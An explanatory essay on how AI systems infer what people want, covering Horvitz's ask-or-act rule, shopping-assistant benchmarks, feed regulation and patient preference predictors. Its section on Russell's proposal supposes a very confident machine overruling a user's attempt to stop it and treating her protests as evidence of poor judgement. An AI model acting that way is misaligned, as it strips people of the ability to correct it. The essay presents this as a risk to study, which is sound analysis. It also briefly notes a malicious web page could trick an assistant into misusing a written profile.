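The rule works well only if the numbers in it are accurate. An assistant that reports 96 per cent confidence but is right 80 per cent of the time will book when it should have asked. A company that earns commission on tickets may also underestimate the harm of an unwanted booking, which is a reason to let users set the numbers. LookOut let people enter their own values or choose how confident it had to be before it asked or acted. The rule should apply only to actions the user has already allowed, because correctly predicting that she would agree is not the same as having her permission.

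The sums also hold only if the listener always has an answer. Suppose she sometimes doesn't, and the assistant then does what it would have done without asking. At 50 per cent it would have done nothing, so the question is worth asking if she has an answer more than one time in five. At 90 per cent it would have booked, which is worth 7, and an answer can raise that only to 9, so the question is worth asking only if she has an answer more than half the time. If she has never heard of the trio, she may have no answer, or she may make one up on the spot.

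### A machine that is unsure what people value

In Horvitz's rule, the program is unsure whether the user has a particular goal, but someone has already set the values of 10 and 20. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine should be unsure about those values too. Its only aim would be to satisfy people's preferences, which it would not know at first and would learn about mainly from their behaviour.

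Russell's main concern is whether people could still correct a very capable machine. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would usually prevent it from achieving the objective. A machine that is unsure what people want can instead treat an attempt to stop it as evidence that it was about to do something they don't want.

Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 4 on average. If the machine lets her stop the plan, and she stops it only when it is bad for her, the average rises to 8. But if the machine were certain that the plan was worth 10, it would expect no gain from letting her decide.

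People make mistakes, though, which can weaken the machine's reason to let them decide. Suppose the user also stops one good plan in ten by mistake.

| The machine's confidence that the plan is good | Value of going ahead | Value of letting her decide |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 7.2 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.9 |

When the machine is 99 per cent confident, it calculates that overruling her will give a better result. That might be right if its confidence were justified. But a machine that learns preferences from behaviour must assume something about how people make mistakes, and none of the methods we have seen detects when that assumption is false. A music assistant that classed the listener's requests for jazz as mistakes could become very confident that she wanted dance tracks, and it would treat her protests as further evidence of poor judgement.

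Russell's proposal therefore gives a machine a reason to accept correction, which Horvitz's program lacks because its values are fixed. That reason lasts only while the machine is unsure what people want, so designers would have to keep the machine from becoming too sure too soon. The proposal also works best when people know what they want and the only difficulty is inferring it.

### Do assistants ask the right questions?

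Many shoppers don't know enough about a product to say what they want. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for hiking boots and mentions her size, budget and favourite colour. She doesn't know that boots come in different widths, or that tread depth affects where she can walk safely. If the assistant asks how deep a tread she prefers, she can't answer until it has taught her what the depth affects.

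One paper sorts a product's features by what a shopper needs before she can say which version she prefers. In a test of the idea, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater with an assistant's help. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, they could answer a question directly, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation.

| What the shopper needs | Example | How often people then stated a preference |
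|---|---|---|
| Only a question | Price or size | They answered directly |
| Examples | Something she knows she likes when she sees it | 85% |
| An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric | 75% |

Nobody answered all ten questions directly, and 44 per cent of people used all three kinds of help. People also differed in which features they needed help with. These results support the claim that questions alone are often not enough. However, the preferences people stated afterwards might not have lasted, and different examples might have produced different preferences.

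Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test of shopping assistants with simulated customers. Each customer corresponds to a real person in a dataset of clothes, films or books, and her target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. At first she knows only a few of her preferences. The assistant talks to her for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of tens of thousands of items, and recommends five. She then picks one, using only the preferences she has become aware of. The assistant succeeds if she picks the target.

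Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when the researchers gave it the customer's full preferences at the start, but the pair succeeded 27.6 per cent of the time when it had to talk to her. In these conversations, none of the five models tested did better than 56 per cent on clothes, 46 per cent on films or 20 per cent on books.

The models typically asked six to ten questions in a conversation and showed several items. But they hardly ever explained anything, although their instructions included a summary of the theory about what shoppers need. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm what the customer had already said. For example, it asked a customer who had requested a film with a strong female lead how strict she was about that. By Horvitz's rule, such a question is a waste because the assistant is already nearly certain of the answer.

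GPT-5.2 also ended 37 per cent of its conversations after two turns and spent far longer than the others searching the catalogue. That helped with clothes, where it did best. On films and books, the smaller and older GPT-4.1 mini did much better by talking for longer and searching less, since extra searching helps little when customers haven't yet worked out what to look for.

Two further experiments suggest that these models do better when customers are told more about the items, but not when the models know more about customers' pasts. In one, the researchers gave two of the models each customer's past ratings or purchases, which might have let them infer her preferences without asking. Both models did worse in all three kinds of shopping, though a model with better methods might make more of the same history. In the other, the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of items with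 complete lists of features, so that customers learned more from each example, and GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent.

The scores are not a reliable measure of how often assistants fail with real shoppers. The researchers used statistics about past purchases to work out which features each customer needs help with, and some of the results are strange. All 100 clothes shoppers need to see examples before they can say whether they want something waterproof, and all 100 readers need a technical explanation before they can have a preference about a book's author. Another language model interpreted what the assistants said, and it identified their questions correctly only 74 per cent of the time. More capable assistants may do better than these five.

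CoShop's customers also differ from real people because the researchers fix their preferences in advance. The customers become aware of these preferences but never change them. An assistant can therefore help them only by revealing what they want, whereas it might persuade a real shopper to want something else. A high score wouldn't show that an assistant avoids such persuasion.

Another benchmark, *AcCoRD* (2026), includes customers who want something that isn't available and have to settle for something else, and customers who form a preference only when they come across an unusual option. Both are common in real shops. An assistant that asks all its questions at the start will miss a preference formed while shopping, because the customer doesn't have it yet.

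A useful assistant might play our listener a minute each of bebop and modal jazz, explain how they differ, and then ask which she would like more of, instead of asking at the start which she prefers.

### Letting people describe what they want

A recommender could also let people tell it what they want whenever they like. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) argues that designers should listen to what users say about the items they like, the control they want and how the system seems to them, as well as watching what they do. The aim is to build recommenders that help people live as they would like to. Someone who wants to eat better needs suggestions about what to choose in future, and a system can't work those out only from a record of what she eats now.

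In 2016 it was hard to build a recommender that could use such statements, because most recommenders relied on tables of behaviour. Language models make it much easier. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, propose recommenders that keep a description of each user's preferences in ordinary language. The user could read the description, correct it, and ask why she had seen a particular post. If our listener wrote "I'm tired of dance music and want to learn about jazz", the system could act on it without waiting for months of jazz plays.

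Such a system would need less surveillance because it could judge a post by reading it instead of recording how thousands of people reacted to it. Lazar and colleagues cite research in which recommenders that used written profiles did about as well as matrix factorisation. They acknowledge that no one has yet shown that language models can track one person's preferences over a long time. A written profile is also sensitive, and a malicious web page might trick an assistant into misusing it.

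Versions of this idea have reached the public since late 2025. Instagram shows users a list of the short-video topics it has inferred they like and lets them edit it. Threads lets users ask for more or less of something by writing a post addressed to its algorithm. MySky, the Bluesky feed mentioned earlier, is another example.

Most people will probably ignore these controls. Lazar and colleagues report that only a small minority of people have used the controls feeds have offered in the past, and they say there is no easy solution to the burden that controls place on users. Some people may not know the controls exist, some may have tried one and seen no difference, and others may be content with their feed, so we can't assume that everyone who leaves the settings alone approves of them.

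Horvitz's rule suggests a less demanding design, in which the service keeps inferring preferences in the background and asks only when an answer would change a lot of what it does. For example, it could ask, "You've played mostly dance music this year. Is that still what you want?" Asking this before every song would be too annoying, but a single answer takes a few seconds and could improve hundreds of recommendations. If it improves each of the next 200 by a tenth of a point, the total gain is 20 points, compared with the 1 point lost by asking.

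### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly regulated feeds by limiting what platforms may do with inferences. In the European Union, Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests. The article doesn't stop a platform from making the profiled version the default, so few people will benefit if few change their settings.

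New York and California passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from giving minors a feed that selects posts using data about them, unless a parent consents. Both laws make exceptions for what a minor has expressly asked for, such as posts by someone they subscribe to. The laws therefore restrict acting on inferred preferences but let platforms act on some stated ones. New York left many details to rules written by its attorney general. The trade association NetChoice challenged California's law, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it.

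Removing inferences doesn't necessarily improve a feed. In the Alibaba experiment, customers who lost their personal recommendations had to search harder for what they wanted. A teenager who follows only accounts that make her miserable will still see them in a feed that shows the latest posts. The laws make most sense if platforms' inferences about young people tend to reflect what they can't stop watching, and if few teenagers will go looking for a setting.

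### Patients who cannot be asked

Sometimes a decision can't wait and there is nobody to ask. If a woman is unconscious in hospital, her doctors may need to know whether she would want them to try to restart her heart if it stopped. She could have left instructions in an advance directive, but *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people don't write one, and that existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises.

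A relative usually has to decide. In many countries she is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, rather than what she would prefer or thinks is best for the patient. This standard is known as *substituted judgement*. Relatives find this distressing, and a systematic review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, which also discusses adults, found that they were wrong in about a third of cases. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), even close relatives are rarely right more than 68 per cent of the time.

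In 2014 the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various situations, and about their age, sex, religion, education, health and attitudes. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which wishes. Doctors could then enter an unconscious patient's characteristics and get the probability that she would want a treatment. Like collaborative filtering, the method predicts one person's wishes from those of similar people.

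Critics objected that predicting a patient's choice from traits such as age and religion treats her as a member of a group. A model might correctly predict from these traits that a devout woman of 80 would refuse resuscitation, but still ignore her own reasons for refusing. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed adapting a language model to each patient using material by or about her. They hoped it would act as a "digital psychological twin" and predict what she would say if she could speak.

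### How accurate are the predictors?

Researchers have begun to test predictors of both kinds. Starke and colleagues built the first working predictor that used machine learning (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025). They used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland who had taken part in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third used more information about the person's own preferences.

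All three models predicted people's wishes better than their partners did. The best was right 70.6 per cent of the time on people it hadn't learned from, which is similar to or slightly better than the usual estimates of relatives' accuracy. But if 68 per cent of people wanted resuscitation, a doctor could be almost as accurate without a model by assuming that everyone wanted it.

Language models have produced similar or higher figures, but on weaker tests. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 predicted about 70 per cent of choices between two cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. The 50 patients were synthetic, though based on the answers of real people with a history of cancer. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports that an early prototype of a personalised predictor, which a team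 in Singapore is developing, agreed with participants 86.7 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without the number of participants, and it would mean less if people saw the prototype's suggestion before answering, since predicted ratings influence the ratings people give.

These tests compare predictions with what people say while they are well enough to answer, and people may change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict. A model that matched every survey answer could still be wrong about many of these patients when a decision was needed, and so could a relative who remembered exactly what her mother said five years ago.

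Doctors also cannot find out afterwards whether a prediction was right. If they withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask her. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) accept in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that this problem affects every method. They suggest comparing relatives and predictors on hypothetical cases, and studying people shortly before they lose the ability to decide. Researchers could record these patients' wishes, then test how well a predictor does using only information from before that point.

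### What a probability can and can't settle

Suppose a predictor gives a 75 per cent chance that the unconscious woman would refuse resuscitation. We can use Horvitz's method to decide whether that is high enough to withhold it, but doing nothing is no longer a neutral option, and asking isn't possible. Say that letting her die when she wanted to live would be a harm of 100, and resuscitating her when she didn't want it would be a harm of 20. Doctors should then withhold resuscitation only if the chance that she would refuse is above 100/120, or about 83 per cent, so at 75 per cent they should try to save her.

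But another patient might dread surviving with severe brain damage far more than dying. If we swap the weights on the two mistakes, the threshold falls to 17 per cent, and a 75 per cent chance is more than enough. The right threshold depends on the patient's own values, which nobody knows. A predictor that gives only the probability of a yes or a no leaves those values out, so a personalised one would also have to estimate how bad each mistake would be for her.

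Whether personalised predictors would add anything is disputed. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if there is good evidence of what a patient would want, her family and doctors can use it directly, and if there isn't, a model has nothing relevant to learn from. This is persuasive at the extremes. Someone who repeatedly told her daughter that she never wanted to be on a ventilator doesn't need a predictor, and a thousand messages about football would reveal little about whether the sender would want one. But much of the evidence about a person lies in between, such as a remark about a neighbour's stroke, an angry email about her father's last months in hospital, or years of religious practice. A program might find and combine such evidence better than an exhausted daughter could, although only a trial could show this.

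A personalised model might also wrongly base its answer on opinions common in its general training data, while expressing them in the patient's style. Relatives might find this more convincing than a bare percentage, despite having less reason to trust it. Earp and colleagues agree that language models are sensitive to how people phrase their requests, but point out that human relatives are too. They think tests should compare the models with relatives.

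Records of past decisions can also mislead. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* points out that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of long-standing mistrust. A model trained on those records would predict that a Black patient is more likely to want resuscitation. That prediction would reflect some patients' values, but for others it would mistake a well-founded fear that doctors might give up on them too early for a wish for aggressive treatment.

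Predictions would also affect the people who have to decide. Earp and colleagues hope that a prediction would comfort relatives who now have to decide alone. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the opposite worry, that families and doctors might feel bound to follow an accurate predictor even when they believe another choice would be better for the patient. Nobody should feel bound by a predictor that is about 70 per cent accurate. A daughter who has strong reasons to think the model is wrong about her mother may well be right, and a hospital could say so in its instructions. The worry would become more serious if the predictors improved.

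People can avoid some of this difficulty by using a predictor before they need one. Ballantyne and Style suggest that it could draft a person's advance directive, which she would then correct, perhaps with her family, and Earp and colleagues welcome the idea. The Singapore team is also designing its predictor to show people which of their values lead to each suggestion and where those values conflict. A year earlier, the woman in hospital could have seen a model's prediction that she would refuse resuscitation, and corrected it by saying that she wanted to live.
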